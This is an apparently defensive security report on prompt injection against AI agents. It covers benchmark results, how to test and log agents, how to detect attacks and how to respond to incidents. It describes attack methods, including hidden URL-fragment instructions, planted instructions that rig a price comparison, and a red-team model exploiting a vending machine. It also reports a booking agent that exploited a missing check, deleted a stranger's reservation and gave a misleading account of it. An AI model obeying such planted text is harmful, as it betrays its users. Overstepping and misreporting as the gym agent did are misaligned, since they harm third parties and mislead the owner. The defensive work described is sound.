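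OpenAI uses GPT-Red both to train its models and to test them, although it keeps some test situations out of the training. Attacks from elsewhere are therefore a fairer test. The security company Gray Swan ran a public competition to attack AI agents and made a benchmark from attacks that people found. The attacks try to steal or destroy data, take over a system or make a payment. Both Anthropic and OpenAI report results on versions of it:

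| Model | Attack set | Who ran the test | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, no added guardrails | 1,130 attacks | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 1,130 attacks | Anthropic | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,130 attacks | Anthropic | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,130 attacks | Anthropic | 43.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,810 attacks | Gray Swan, with OpenAI | 27.0% |
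| GPT-6 Astra, safeguards on | 1,810 attacks | Gray Swan, with OpenAI | 8.5% |

Sol appears twice because its result rose from 20 to 27 per cent on the larger set. The table therefore doesn't show that Astra is four times as easy to attack as Opus 5. Within each set, though, the differences between models are large enough to matter when choosing one. They are larger still in a newer Gray Swan comparison. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives attack success rates from that comparison, ranging from 2.3 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3 per cent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Fakti.bg doesn't give the number of attempts, so these figures can't be compared with those in the table.

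Anthropic also tested its models with and without guardrails. The attackers were an automated Gray Swan tool in the coding and computer-use tests, and professional testers in the browser test. These results are for models that reason through a problem before answering, which Anthropic calls "thinking":

| Test | Model | Attempts that worked, without and with guardrails | Scenarios with at least one success, without and with |
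|---|---|---|---|
| Coding: 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Opus 4.8 | 7.03%, 2.09% | 23, 15 |
| | Opus 5 | 0.56%, 0.18% | 13, 4 |
| Operating a computer by its screen: 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each | Opus 4.8 | 7.14%, 5.11% | 7, 8 |
| | Opus 5 | 0.54%, 0.25% | 1, 1 |
| Using a web browser: 129 scenarios, 10 attempts each | Opus 4.8 | 31.5%, 0.08% | 81, 1 |
| | Opus 5 | 3.70%, 0% | 11, 0 |

In the coding test, the probes stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. They helped Opus 4.8 much less when it operated a computer, and the number of broken scenarios there rose by one, presumably by chance. The browser test had the strongest guardrails, with both the probes and the classifier for tool calls, and they stopped nearly every attack. That test also used different attacks, so the table can't show how much of the improvement came from the classifier.

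In the coding and computer-use tests, moving from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 helped more than adding guardrails to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. But Opus 5.5 also refused malicious requests from users less often than the other models in that comparison, so a good injection result is weak evidence that a model will resist misuse by a company's own staff.

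### Attacks that ask for a small change

Many test attacks ask for something unrelated to the user's task, such as advertising a product or changing a password. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, tested attacks that ask for a slightly wrong answer to the user's request. In their example, a user asks for a workshop announcement based on planning notes that give a 10 a.m. start. An attacker has added an instruction to the notes to announce 11 a.m. instead, and the resulting announcement looks normal.

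The researchers gave seven models tasks from ten existing datasets, including answering questions, summarising documents and completing code. An attacker had three attempts at each task, using instructions that were the same for every model. The table shows how often at least one attempt worked:

| Model | Unrelated request | Small error in the answer | Harmful change related to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
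| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 19.2% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 33.0% | 13.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9% | 35.7% | 12.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1% | 36.2% | 14.5% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2% | 36.7% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5% | 51.3% | 32.8% |

Even Meta-SecAlign, which its developers trained specifically to resist prompt injection, accepted a small error in more than a third of the tasks, though it rejected nearly all the unrelated requests. The other six models had a system message labeling the document as untrusted, but they also accepted small errors more often than unrelated requests.

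Agents had the same weakness. On two sets of agent tasks, again with three attempts, small errors got through in 7.5 to 43.4 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the task set, while unrelated requests got through in at most 6.3 per cent. One small-error attack tried to make a banking agent schedule a regular payment of 51 instead of 50.

The results probably overstate the danger somewhat. The models ran with reasoning switched off or set low, and with no guardrails. Some errors were trivial, and three experts who checked a sample from the language tasks judged about 9 per cent of the supposed errors to be acceptable answers. The model that wrote the attacks also knew the user's request and a correct answer, which an outsider often wouldn't. But a supplier, for example, can easily guess that a user will ask how its price compares with others.

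For the procurement agent, this kind of attack is the rigged comparison, which access limits don't prevent. The results suggest that models are also much worse at resisting it than at refusing a request to send out the contract archive.

### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

A 1 per cent success rate sounds safe, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of working and the attempts are independent, each has a 99 per cent chance of failing. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37 per cent. The attacker therefore has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. In general, for a success rate *p* and *n* independent attempts:

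chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With 10 attempts the chance is just under 10 per cent, and with 500 it is over 99 per cent. An attacker can make a hundred attempts just by sending one email to a hundred employees who use the same assistant.

Real attempts are not independent, since an attack that fails once against a well-defended task will probably fail there again. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test in which one attempt succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time, 10 attempts 33.6 per cent and 100 attempts 63 per cent. The formula predicts 38 per cent for 10 attempts and 99 per cent for 100. The formula is therefore useful as a warning about the scale of the risk, but measured results for repeated attempts are better where they exist.

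An average can also hide one very weak spot. In Anthropic's computer-use test of Opus 5 without guardrails, about 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54 per cent) succeeded. All of them came from the same scenario, where about one in 13 attempts worked. In each of the other 13 scenarios, all 200 attempts failed. A company whose agent does something similar to the weak scenario faces a much higher risk than the average suggests.

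Anthropic considers its tests generous to the attacker, because real attackers usually can't practise on the target system and risk detection each time they try. That is often true, but some attackers can practise on a copy, where the owner of the live system won't see their failed attempts. OpenAI let GPT-Red attack a simulation of the AI-run vending machine in its office, and GPT-Red then used what worked there against the real machine. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, got the machine to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order. Khan likewise tested his Cline attack on a copy of the repository.

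### Why the defences are still worth having

Most of the malicious instructions that Google found on public web pages were crude, and a well-trained model is good at resisting crude attacks. This removes much of the everyday risk for a business whose agent reads the open web.

These defences also force a competent attacker to make more attempts. By the same formula, an attacker whose attempts work 30 per cent of the time needs about two for an even chance of success. At 1 per cent, the attacker needs 69, and at 0.2 per cent, nearly 350. If those attempts have to arrive as emails, somebody has many more chances to notice the attack.

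Training and guardrails also interfere little with users' work, whereas CaMeL leaves many tasks unfinished. OpenAI says that training against GPT-Red left its models' normal abilities unaffected and did not make them refuse more legitimate requests, but it measured this with tests it designed itself. For an assistant that has to write free text, training and guardrails may also be the only automatic protection for the content of its answers.

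A 1 per cent failure rate may be acceptable for an assistant that summarises public news, but it is far too high for one that can pay invoices without approval.

### How to read a vendor's claim

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* accurately reports that no attacks succeeded across 129 browser scenarios, but that result applies to Opus 5 inside Anthropic's own product with auto mode on. Without the guardrails, attackers succeeded in 11 of them. A company that builds its own agent on Opus 5 should ask whether it gets the same guardrails or only the model.

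When a test finds no successful attacks in *n* independent trials, the real success rate could still, by a common rule of thumb, be as high as 3 divided by *n*. For 129 scenarios, that is about 2.3 per cent.

A buyer can learn a lot from a few questions:

- Which attacks did the vendor use? In OpenAI's own tests of hidden instructions, Luna was the most resistant of the three GPT-5.6 models and Sol the least. On Gray Swan's attacks the order was reversed.
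- How many attempts did the attacker have, and does the figure count attempts or scenarios? "99.8 per cent resisted" can describe a system that falls to a persistent attacker in several scenarios. Opus 5 with probes is an example: it resisted 99.82 per cent of attempts in the coding test and still failed in 4 of the 40 scenarios.
- Which product and settings did the vendor test? VentureBeat reports that the older Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, while a single attempt worked 17.8 per cent of the time when the model operated a computer by its screen. Thinking made Opus 4.8 more resistant in Anthropic's coding test and less resistant in its browser test.
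- What counted as a success? A test made up of unrelated requests won't reveal whether the system accepts an altered price.
- How much legitimate work did the system complete? Wang and colleagues found that many defences do well in tests because they suppress outside text that a real agent would need.
- Did the attacker know about the defence and adapt to it? VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* points out that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on one type of connection.

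It matters who runs a test, because companies that sell models benefit from low attack success rates and companies that sell protection benefit from high ones. The security company PromptArmor advertises its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, as having the leading attack success rates on models from every provider, and as the only known benchmark with any successful attack on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. But Gray Swan's comparison lists a 2.5 per cent attack success rate against the same model. PromptArmor's claim to be the only one may have been true when the company made it, but a buyer should not rely on it now.

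### How to test the business's own system

A vendor's test covers the vendor's set-up, so the company should also test its own system as employees will use it. The test should use the same model, system prompt, tools, permissions and guardrails, but run on a separate copy with invented data.

Testers take their scope from the threat model and try to cause the worst outcomes it lists. With the procurement agent, they would plant instructions in an offer to try to make the agent send contract prices outside the company, send the accounts department a false message about bank details, and put a wrong figure in the comparison table. They should check the mail server and the finished table to see whether an attack worked, because the agent's own summary may look normal even after a successful attack.

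Each test needs many runs. After 20 runs without a successful attack, the true success rate could still be about 14 per cent. It takes about 300 such runs to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1 per cent, and that result applies only to the attack and set-up tested. Testers should therefore vary the attacks and adapt them to what the system blocks. Automated tools can help with the number of tests required. On a copy of Gray Swan's competition tasks, GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for human testers.

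Chatbots and other systems that users talk to need tests with both single prompts and long conversations, because attack success rates can differ widely between the two. Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested 15 models from five companies with 30,090 single prompts and 1,456 conversations in which the attacker could rephrase a refused request or build up to it. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.7 per cent of the time with single prompts and 24.7 per cent in conversations. Sometimes single prompts were more successful, as with Amazon's Nova Micro, which failed on 64.9 per cent of single prompts but in only 30.9 per cent of conversations.

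The Cisco tests mostly concern users trying to obtain forbidden content, and newer models have replaced several of those tested. The tests provide little evidence about an agent that reads email. For that agent, the equivalent of a long conversation is a series of messages that each look harmless, or a note that it saves to memory and rereads later.

The company should repeat these tests as part of change control, even when only a setting or guardrail changes. In Cisco's tests, switching on the reasoning mode of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of conversation attacks from 88.3 to 43.5 per cent. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), Cisco found no public benchmark or model report showing this difference. A more capable model isn't always more resistant. In Anthropic's browser test without guardrails, 29.7 per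 cent of attempts worked on Claude Mythos 5 and 0.93 per cent on the smaller Sonnet 5.

Cisco recommends that model providers hold back a new version for review if the success rate of the most effective attacks rises by more than three percentage points. A business could use the same threshold if it runs enough tests. With 50 runs, each extra success raises the rate by two points, so two extra successes would cross the threshold and could easily be due to chance. If even one run leaks contract prices outside the company, the team should close that route before trying to lower the average success rate.

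## How can an organisation tell that its AI system is under attack?

An organisation can detect many prompt attacks by comparing what its AI system did with what the user asked for. This requires a record of what the system read and did, which some major AI services keep only if the customer switches on logging. Scanning for suspicious text is less useful on its own, because attacks are probably such a tiny share of what a business system reads that most alerts will be false.

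Ordinary monitoring can miss an attack. In an example from Microsoft, an email agent calls a research agent to look something up online. The research agent finds a page with hidden instructions and returns the page's text, and the email agent then forwards confidential documents to an outsider. No program crashes or slows down, so a dashboard that tracks errors and response times shows no problem.

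### What to log

A trajectory log is a record of what an agent read, planned and did. The table applies advice from David C and from Microsoft's *Observability for Generative AI and agentic AI systems* to the procurement agent that read a supplier's hostile offer.

| What to record | Why | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The user, the time and an identifier for the run | Connects every later step to the original request | An employee's request to compare chair offers |
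| The full input, with the source of each retrieved item | Shows which text may have caused an action | The hostile offer, including its hidden lines, and the sender's address |
| The output | Shows whether the attack changed the answer | The finished comparison |
| Each tool call, with its arguments, result and credential | Shows what the agent did and whose permissions it used | A search for competitors' prices under the employee's account |
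| The versions of the model, system prompt and tools | Shows whether a change made the attack possible | A model update the day before |
| Refused and failed actions | May reveal an attacker's earlier attempts | A blocked email to the supplier |

The source of each item the agent reads is easy to leave out of a log, but investigators need it. If the log contains only tool calls, a search of the contract archive followed by an email looks like normal work. If it also contains sources, an investigator can see that the search began just after the agent read an offer from a stranger.

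The log should contain the text the model received, not just a link to its source, because the content at that link may later change. The issue title used against Cline survived only in a public archive, and a company's shared drive may have no such archive.

Someone may also spread an attack over several messages that each look harmless, so the log has to show how they are connected. Microsoft recommends being able to trace activity for as long as the system's memory lasts. If an agent keeps notes for a year but the company deletes its logs after 30 days, a poisoned note can outlast the evidence of where it came from.

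For credentials, the log should identify the key the agent used without including the key itself. Otherwise anyone who can read the log can steal the keys.

Good records matter more for AI than for conventional software, where investigators can often reproduce a fault by repeating the input. Microsoft points out that a language model may produce different results from the same prompt. The log may then be the only evidence of what happened.

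The agent must not be able to change or delete its own log, which the patching agent in the joint guidance could do. The company also needs to know if someone switches logging off. detection.fyi's *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified* describes an alert for this on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models. Planned maintenance can also trigger the alert, so staff have to check it against approved changes.

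### Privacy and storage costs

A full log records whatever employees type and whatever the agent reads, including contracts, customers' details and questions about illness or pay. That makes it worth stealing, as the theft of stored prompts from Together AI showed.

Leaving prompts out of the logs reduces the personal data they hold but doesn't remove all of it. Microsoft's *Copilot interaction events overview* describes a record format in which file names, document addresses and message identifiers are all marked as personal data.

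Microsoft advises companies to set rules for what they record and how long they keep it, to encrypt the records, and to limit who can read them. For example, a company might keep basic records for a year where its analysts can search them, and the full text for 90 days in a separate store that analysts can open only for a named investigation. Keeping the full text for less time saves money and protects privacy, but makes attacks discovered after the 90 days much harder to explain.

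The text takes up little space. In tests by Xu and colleagues, an undefended agent used about 28,000 tokens per run. At roughly four characters per token, that is about 110 kilobytes, so 10,000 runs a day would produce about 400 gigabytes a year. Much of this text is repeated because the software resends the growing context to the model at each step.

Making the records searchable can cost more than storing them. Lowe (2026) notes in *The Microsoft Copilot Data Connector for Microsoft Sentinel* that customers pay to bring Copilot records into Sentinel, Microsoft's system for searching security logs. Microsoft also charges by the record for auditing employees' use of other companies' AI applications, and keeps those records for 180 days. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* warns that monitoring the text of prompts and responses can also be costly.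 A company with a limited budget should start by monitoring the agents that can reach private data or take actions.

### Which signals are useful

**Failed tool calls** can give the earliest warning. David C expects most attackers to need several attempts, so a series of refused or failed calls may show someone refining an attack before it works. Calls also fail for harmless reasons, such as a mistyped file name. Failures are more suspicious when they repeatedly occur after the agent reads text from the same sender, or when the agent tries something it has never needed to do. Failed calls won't expose an attacker who practises elsewhere, as Khan did on a copy of Cline's repository.

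**Access unrelated to the request** is often a stronger sign. An agent asked to compare offers for chairs has no reason to open the payroll folder. In the GitHub demonstration, the user asked about issues on a public repository, and the agent read private repositories. This check is easiest for an agent with one job, because the company can list in advance what that job requires. It is harder for a general assistant, which may have good reasons to open almost anything.

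**New outbound destinations** include email addresses the company has never written to, web servers it has never contacted, and public places on familiar services such as GitHub. A procurement agent contacts new suppliers fairly often, so a new address alone is weak evidence of an attack, but one that receives a file from the contract archive needs immediate attention.

**Decoy credentials** are fake keys or passwords that no employee or program has any reason to use. The company can put one in the contract archive and set an alert for any attempt to log in with it. Anyone who tries it has almost certainly obtained material they should not have. The bait keys in the Dragos test worked this way, although the researchers put them in prompts. The alert is triggered only if a thief tries the decoy, so it will miss a thief who takes only the prices.

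A company can also look for the decoy in the agent's answers. Microsoft Defender has an alert for credentials that appear in a model's response, which could warn the security team before anyone uses them.

A company has to know what is normal before it can recognise unusual behaviour. Microsoft suggests measuring how often an agent calls each tool, how much material it retrieves and how many tokens it uses, then alerting staff to large changes. A new model or a busy season can change these figures without any attack.

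None of these signals is likely to reveal the rigged comparison, where the agent reads the right files, contacts the right person and reports the wrong price. The company can catch some of these errors by checking answers against their sources. Ordinary software can compare each figure in a price table with the supplier's signed price list, but someone usually has to read the original to check a written summary.

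### Microsoft's playbook for prompt abuse

In March, Microsoft (2026) published a playbook for detecting what it calls prompt abuse. It describes three kinds: attempts to override the system's rules (direct prompt injection or jailbreaks), attempts to extract sensitive information that the user should not see, and indirect prompt injection.

Attempts to extract data are hard to recognise from their wording alone. A request to list every salary in a file is normal from the payroll manager but suspicious from a temporary worker in sales, so a detector needs information about who is asking.

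The playbook has five steps:

1. Find out which AI tools employees use, including unapproved ones, and which sensitive files those tools can reach.
2. Monitor prompts and the use of sensitive data, and remove hidden text from inputs.
3. Restrict which tools and devices can reach internal files.
4. Investigate unusual results by connecting AI activity, outside links and file access, and block access where necessary.
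5. Keep the list of approved tools up to date, extend the monitoring and train users to question AI answers.

Microsoft gives the example of a finance analyst who receives a link to a trusted news site. The sender has added instructions to the end of the web address, after a # sign. Browsers don't send this part of an address to the website, so the page opens normally and the site's logs don't contain the instructions.

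The analyst then asks an unapproved AI tool to summarise the article. The tool puts the whole address into its prompt, including the part after the # sign, and the model writes a much more negative summary than the article justifies. The attack sends no data out and runs no code, but the summary could still influence a financial decision.

To investigate, the security team needs the prompt that the tool assembled. Company monitoring may show only that the analyst used the tool, since the tool belongs to someone else. The team can also check the original email, which contains the full link.

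The playbook is a sensible checklist, but its claim that hidden instructions "cannot mislead summaries" after the second step is too strong. Removing everything after the # sign blocks instructions hidden there, but instructions in the article itself could still reach the model. Each step also relies on Microsoft products, so customers of other companies will need equivalents.

### Reconstructing what Copilot did

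A second playbook, *See What Happened*, followed in June 2026. It covers investigations of Microsoft 365 Copilot and of AI systems that companies build on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. According to Microsoft's announcement, investigators first establish who used the system and when (scope), then what it accessed (context), and only then consider what any alert means (signal).

The records are in several places:

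| Where | What investigators find there |
|---|---|
| Unified Audit Log, in Microsoft's compliance system Purview | Who used Copilot, when and in which application, and which files it accessed |
| CloudAppEvents table, in Defender and Sentinel | Basic details of Copilot use alongside activity in other cloud applications |
| CopilotActivity table, in Sentinel | Copilot use and changes to its settings and plugins |
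| eDiscovery and Data Security Posture Management for AI, both in Purview | The text of prompts and responses |
| SecurityAlert table, in Sentinel | Alerts about AI systems on Azure |
| AzureActivity table, in Sentinel | Administrative actions, such as listing access keys |

Suppose an employee asks Copilot to summarise the week's chair offers and gets an answer that mentions a confidential salary review. An investigation could go like this:

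1. The investigator searches the CopilotActivity table for that employee and morning. A thread identifier shows which messages belong to the same conversation.
2. The investigator lists the files and emails Copilot accessed. According to Microsoft's guide to the audit log, each entry can include the item's name, location and sensitivity label, what Copilot did with it and whether that succeeded. The offers belong in this list, and the salary review does not.
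3. The investigator checks the warning flags. One flag marks an individual file or email in which Microsoft's software detected indirect prompt injection, so it may point straight to the hostile offer. Another marks a user's message as a jailbreak attempt.
4. The audit log doesn't include the conversation's text, so the investigator looks up the same user and time in Purview and reads the prompt and response there.
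5. Mail and network records can then show whether the salary review left the company.

The second step is useful even if nobody finds the hostile text. The trade publication TechInformed reports that the playbook uses the list of accessed items to estimate the "blast radius", or how much data the incident may have exposed.

AI systems on Azure need a different search. TechInformed describes one that looks for administrative actions within an hour of an alert about credentials in a model's response. If someone listed access keys in that hour, they may have used the leaked credentials to gain more access. The company should replace the credentials even if the search finds nothing.

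For agents, the playbook adds searches that show which are active, which have outside tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, and which people can use without signing in. When an agent doesn't require sign-in, investigators may never learn who typed the prompt. Microsoft's *A365 Observability solution for Sentinel* brings records of agents' tool use into the same system.

#### Flags and counts are only leads

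The audit log guide says the jailbreak flag shows whether a user's message was a jailbreak attempt. But according to TechInformed, the playbook treats the flag as a potential signal, not a confirmed attack. A flagged message might come from a security tester, or from an employee asking about an article on jailbreaks. Even a genuine attempt may have failed, and the flag alone doesn't show what Copilot did next.

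The lack of a flag is weak evidence too, since the EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's classifier.

TechInformed also reports that the playbook treats more than 50 Copilot events per user in an hour as unusual enough to check, though Microsoft's announcement doesn't mention this figure. Heavy users, automated tasks and testing can all exceed it without an attack. EchoLeak needed only one email and one ordinary question to Copilot, so an attack like it would stay far below 50. The count is better suited to catching someone who is using a stolen account to search for data in bulk. Each company should adjust the threshold to its own staff, since 50 events may be normal for an analyst but very unusual for a receptionist.

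#### Empty results

A log search that returns no results may only mean that logging wasn't set up. Lepakshi (2025), in *Investigating M365 Copilot Activity with Sentinel & Defender XDR*, explains that searches of the CloudAppEvents table return nothing if the company hasn't set up the Defender service that fills it. According to Microsoft's *Enable Diagnostic Logging for AI Services and Agents*, Azure AI Services, Azure OpenAI and Copilot Studio each need their own logging set-up.

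The supplier's records can also have gaps. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes one that Microsoft fixed. A company can check for gaps by asking Copilot to summarise a harmless test file, then checking whether and how soon the file appears in the log.

### What Amazon records

Amazon Bedrock's log has almost the opposite strengths and weaknesses to Copilot's, as AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* shows. The comparison is not exact, because Copilot is a finished assistant and Bedrock is a service that companies use to build their own.

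| | Microsoft 365 Copilot audit log | Amazon Bedrock invocation log |
|---|---|---|
| Switched on by default | Yes, if the company has auditing enabled | No |
| Text of prompts and responses | No, kept elsewhere in Purview | Yes |
| Who made the request | The user | The account or role that called the model |
| Sources the system used | Listed individually | Not listed separately |
| Model | Name, version and provider | Model identifier |
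| Attack flags | Yes | None in the standard record |

Bedrock customers get the full text once they enable logging, but they have to work out for themselves where each passage came from. If an application uses one role for all its users, the log shows which application made a request but not which employee. Developers can add labels to each request. An anonymous user number and a run identifier would be good choices.

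The log also doesn't cover everything. It captures calls through bedrock-runtime, one of Bedrock's access points, but not calls through others such as bedrock-mantle. Very long requests and responses go into separate files, and the customer has to set up storage for them. The log can include the model's request to use a tool, but the customer's own software carries out the action and has to record the result.

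Before relying on either company's log, the security team can run one of its planted-instruction tests and try to reconstruct what happened from the records alone. Microsoft suggests that a system may not be ready for release if this can't be done.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose an organisation's AI systems receive one million inputs in a month, of which 100 are hostile. A detector catches 95 per cent of the hostile inputs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. These numbers are invented because nobody has good figures for how many attacks reach businesses.

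The detector finds 95 of the 100 attacks. It also flags 1 per cent of the 999,900 harmless inputs, which is 9,999. The security team therefore gets 10,094 alerts, and fewer than one in 100 is real. At five minutes per alert, checking them would take one analyst about 21 working weeks.

The detector has not become less accurate. Harmless inputs outnumber hostile ones by almost 10,000 to one, so even a small error rate produces far more false alerts than real ones. The table shows what happens if the organisation changes the detector or adds a second signal:

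| Method | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 8.7% |
| First detector plus a second signal | 76 | about 100 | 43% |

Cutting the false alarm rate to a tenth removes about nine in ten alerts, because nearly all alerts are false alarms. Catching every attack would not reduce the number of alerts to review. A buyer should therefore ask a vendor how often its detector flags harmless inputs, then measure this on the company's own email and documents. A law firm's contracts, for example, are full of instructions and might cause many more false alarms than the vendor's test data.

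In the last row, the team investigates an alert immediately only if a second signal appears in the same run, such as an email to a new address. If this signal appears with 80 per cent of the hostile inputs and 1 per cent of the harmless ones, the team would immediately check 76 of the 95 real alerts and 1 per cent of the false ones, or 176 alerts in total. At five minutes each, this would take about 15 hours.

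However, 24 attacks now escape immediate attention instead of five. Some may be attempts that the model ignored, which would explain why no strange action followed. Others may be rigged comparisons, which can do harm without any strange action. The team should keep the single alerts and check a sample of them.

The calculation also assumes that harmless inputs set off the two signals independently. Two text scanners would probably both flag the same newsletter about prompt injection, so the second would remove few false alarms. Combining signals from different places works better, for example suspicious text in an offer, a search outside the task and a new recipient.

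Splunk's *M365 Copilot Jailbreak Attempts* applies a similar idea. By default, the detection rule records a risk event, which can add to other evidence about a user but doesn't by itself create a finding for an analyst. But one alert about the use of a decoy credential justifies an investigation, because such use has very few innocent explanations.

Grouping alerts also helps. If one attacker sends the same email to 80 employees, the team should see one case with 80 recipients. The same applies to a harmless newsletter that triggers the detector in every inbox.

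### Security tools can be fooled too

Security teams increasingly use language models to sort alerts and examine suspicious messages. Microsoft describes a system in which its Security Copilot classifies employee-reported emails as phishing, suspicious, spam or legitimate. Because the model has to read each email, an attacker can include instructions intended to get a verdict of "legitimate". Cloudflare similarly found scripts containing text meant to mislead its malware detection.

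Logs can carry an attack in the same way. If an analyst asks an AI assistant to summarise the week's blocked prompts, the assistant reads every one of them and may follow the instructions they contain. If the assistant can also close alerts or change firewall rules, an attacker whose prompt was blocked the first time could use it to act with the security team's permissions.

The design advice for other agents also applies here. The model that reads a suspicious email should have no tools and should return only one of a few fixed verdicts. Ordinary software can use that verdict to raise an alert's priority, but never to close the alert. Checks that don't depend on the message's wording, such as whether it came from the domain it claims, should run regardless of the verdict.

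## What should responders do once an AI system has been compromised?

Responders should first stop the AI system from acting, then preserve what it has read and stored, and then find out how the hostile text got in. Most of this is standard practice for security incidents, as described in NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (SP 800-61 Revision 3, 2025), which isn't specific to AI. AI systems complicate the work because hostile text can stay in an agent's memory after a restart, and the same prompt can produce a different result each time.

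### Triage: an error, a shortcut or an attack?

Suppose the procurement agent's comparison table lists a supplier's chairs at £82 each, but the supplier's written offer is £118. The model may have misread the offer. The agent may have looked for a lower price somewhere it wasn't authorised to look. Or the supplier may have planted an instruction to report £82.

An agent can do harm without any attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) discussed one such case on 11 August 2026, a day after ABC News reported it. A man named Andrew had asked OpenClaw, running on Anthropic's Claude, to book him into a gym class. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation*, the agent said it had booked places months further ahead than the gym's rules allowed. Andrew then asked whether he could move up from fourth on the waiting list for another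 class. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and it removed the person at the top of the list. In a message quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system*, it told Andrew that the removal was a test that "actually went through". Andrew asked the agent to put the person back, but it couldn't.

ASD calls this specification gaming, where an agent finds a shortcut or loophole that technically achieves the goal but conflicts with what the user intended. The published accounts mention no planted instructions. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) called the case Australia's first known autonomous AI hack, while IBTimes UK noted that no Australian regulator or police force had publicly called it an attack.

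Andrew needed to make his agent ask before it changed anything on someone else's system, and the gym's software supplier needed to add the missing check. An outsider had already changed another customer's booking, and the next outsider might do so deliberately.

The case also shows why responders should not rely on the agent's own account or on summaries of it. IBTimes UK says the agent gave Andrew the removed person's first place, but according to the agent's message he moved from fourth to third, as he would if one person ahead of him were removed. The booking system's records would be better evidence than either account.

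For a company's own agent, the trajectory log is the best place to start:

| | Model error | Unapproved shortcut | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | The model gave a wrong answer or chose a wrong step | The agent pursued the user's goal in a way the user had not approved | Someone used text to make the system do something its owner did not intend |
| What the log often shows | The expected sources and tools, but a wrong result | Unexpected tool calls that help with the user's request | Unexpected tool calls, or a changed answer, after the system read text that asked for them |
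| Example | A misread price | A stranger removed from a waiting list | Contract prices sent to a supplier |
| Main repair | Check important answers against their sources | Restrict permissions or require approval | Remove the hostile text and the access that made it harmful |

A rigged comparison can look the same in the log as a misread price, because the agent was supposed to read the offer anyway. When that happens, responders can run the task on an isolated copy of the system, say 50 times with the offer as it arrived and 50 times without the suspicious passage. If £82 appears in 14 of the first 50 runs and in none of the others, the passage is almost certainly the cause. If it appears about equally often in both sets, a model error is more likely. The test can't show intent, since a supplier might have left an old price in the file by mistake.

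Responders should begin containment without waiting for this test. Microsoft argues in its guidance on AI incident response that escalating late can do far more harm than escalating unnecessarily. A shortcut can also be a security incident itself, because NIST's definition includes violations of a company's security or acceptable use policies.

NIST recommends a quick first review to confirm that an incident happened and judge how urgent it is. Responders then rank incidents by factors such as the importance of the affected system, the data involved and how easily the company can recover, rather than handling them in order of arrival. Microsoft adds that the setting matters more for AI than traditional measures suggest, since a wrong answer about medicine is more serious than one about trivia. The setting also affects how serious the £82 error is. It matters little if the company wants six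 chairs, but could be expensive if the company is about to sign a five-year contract.

The first report of a compromise may come from outside the company. NIST advises companies to give third parties a way to report problems, including claims that one of the company's systems is attacking theirs. If a company's agent did what Andrew's did, the company might first hear about it from the gym. Companies also need someone to read these reports, as Cline's failure to answer Khan shows.

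### Containment: suspend the tools first

Microsoft advises stopping the harm before investigating its cause, although the investigation can begin while containment is still under way. Its suggested measures include disabling a feature, filtering content and limiting access. With an agent, it makes sense to start with access, because a filter may miss a reworded attack while a disconnected email tool can't send anything. The team responsible for the procurement agent could work in this order:

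1. **Suspend tools and connections.** Start with the tools that send, pay, change or delete, then disconnect outside services and other agents. Make the change in the software that carries out the tool calls. Telling the model to stop only adds another instruction to its context, which it may not follow. Cancel scheduled tasks and hold any messages waiting to go out.
2. **Revoke credentials.** Include the agent's own credentials and any key or password that appeared in its context. Suspending the agent doesn't stop a thief who has already copied a key. Try each old credential afterwards to confirm that it no longer works, as Cline's staff now do.
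3. **Preserve the context and logs.** Copy them to a place the agent can't reach, along with the system prompt, the tool settings and the model version. Pause any automatic deletion. Move the hostile email out of employees' mailboxes, but keep the original.
4. **Isolate memory and knowledge bases.** Copy them as they are, then stop every agent from reading or writing to them, including agents that aren't under suspicion but share the same store.

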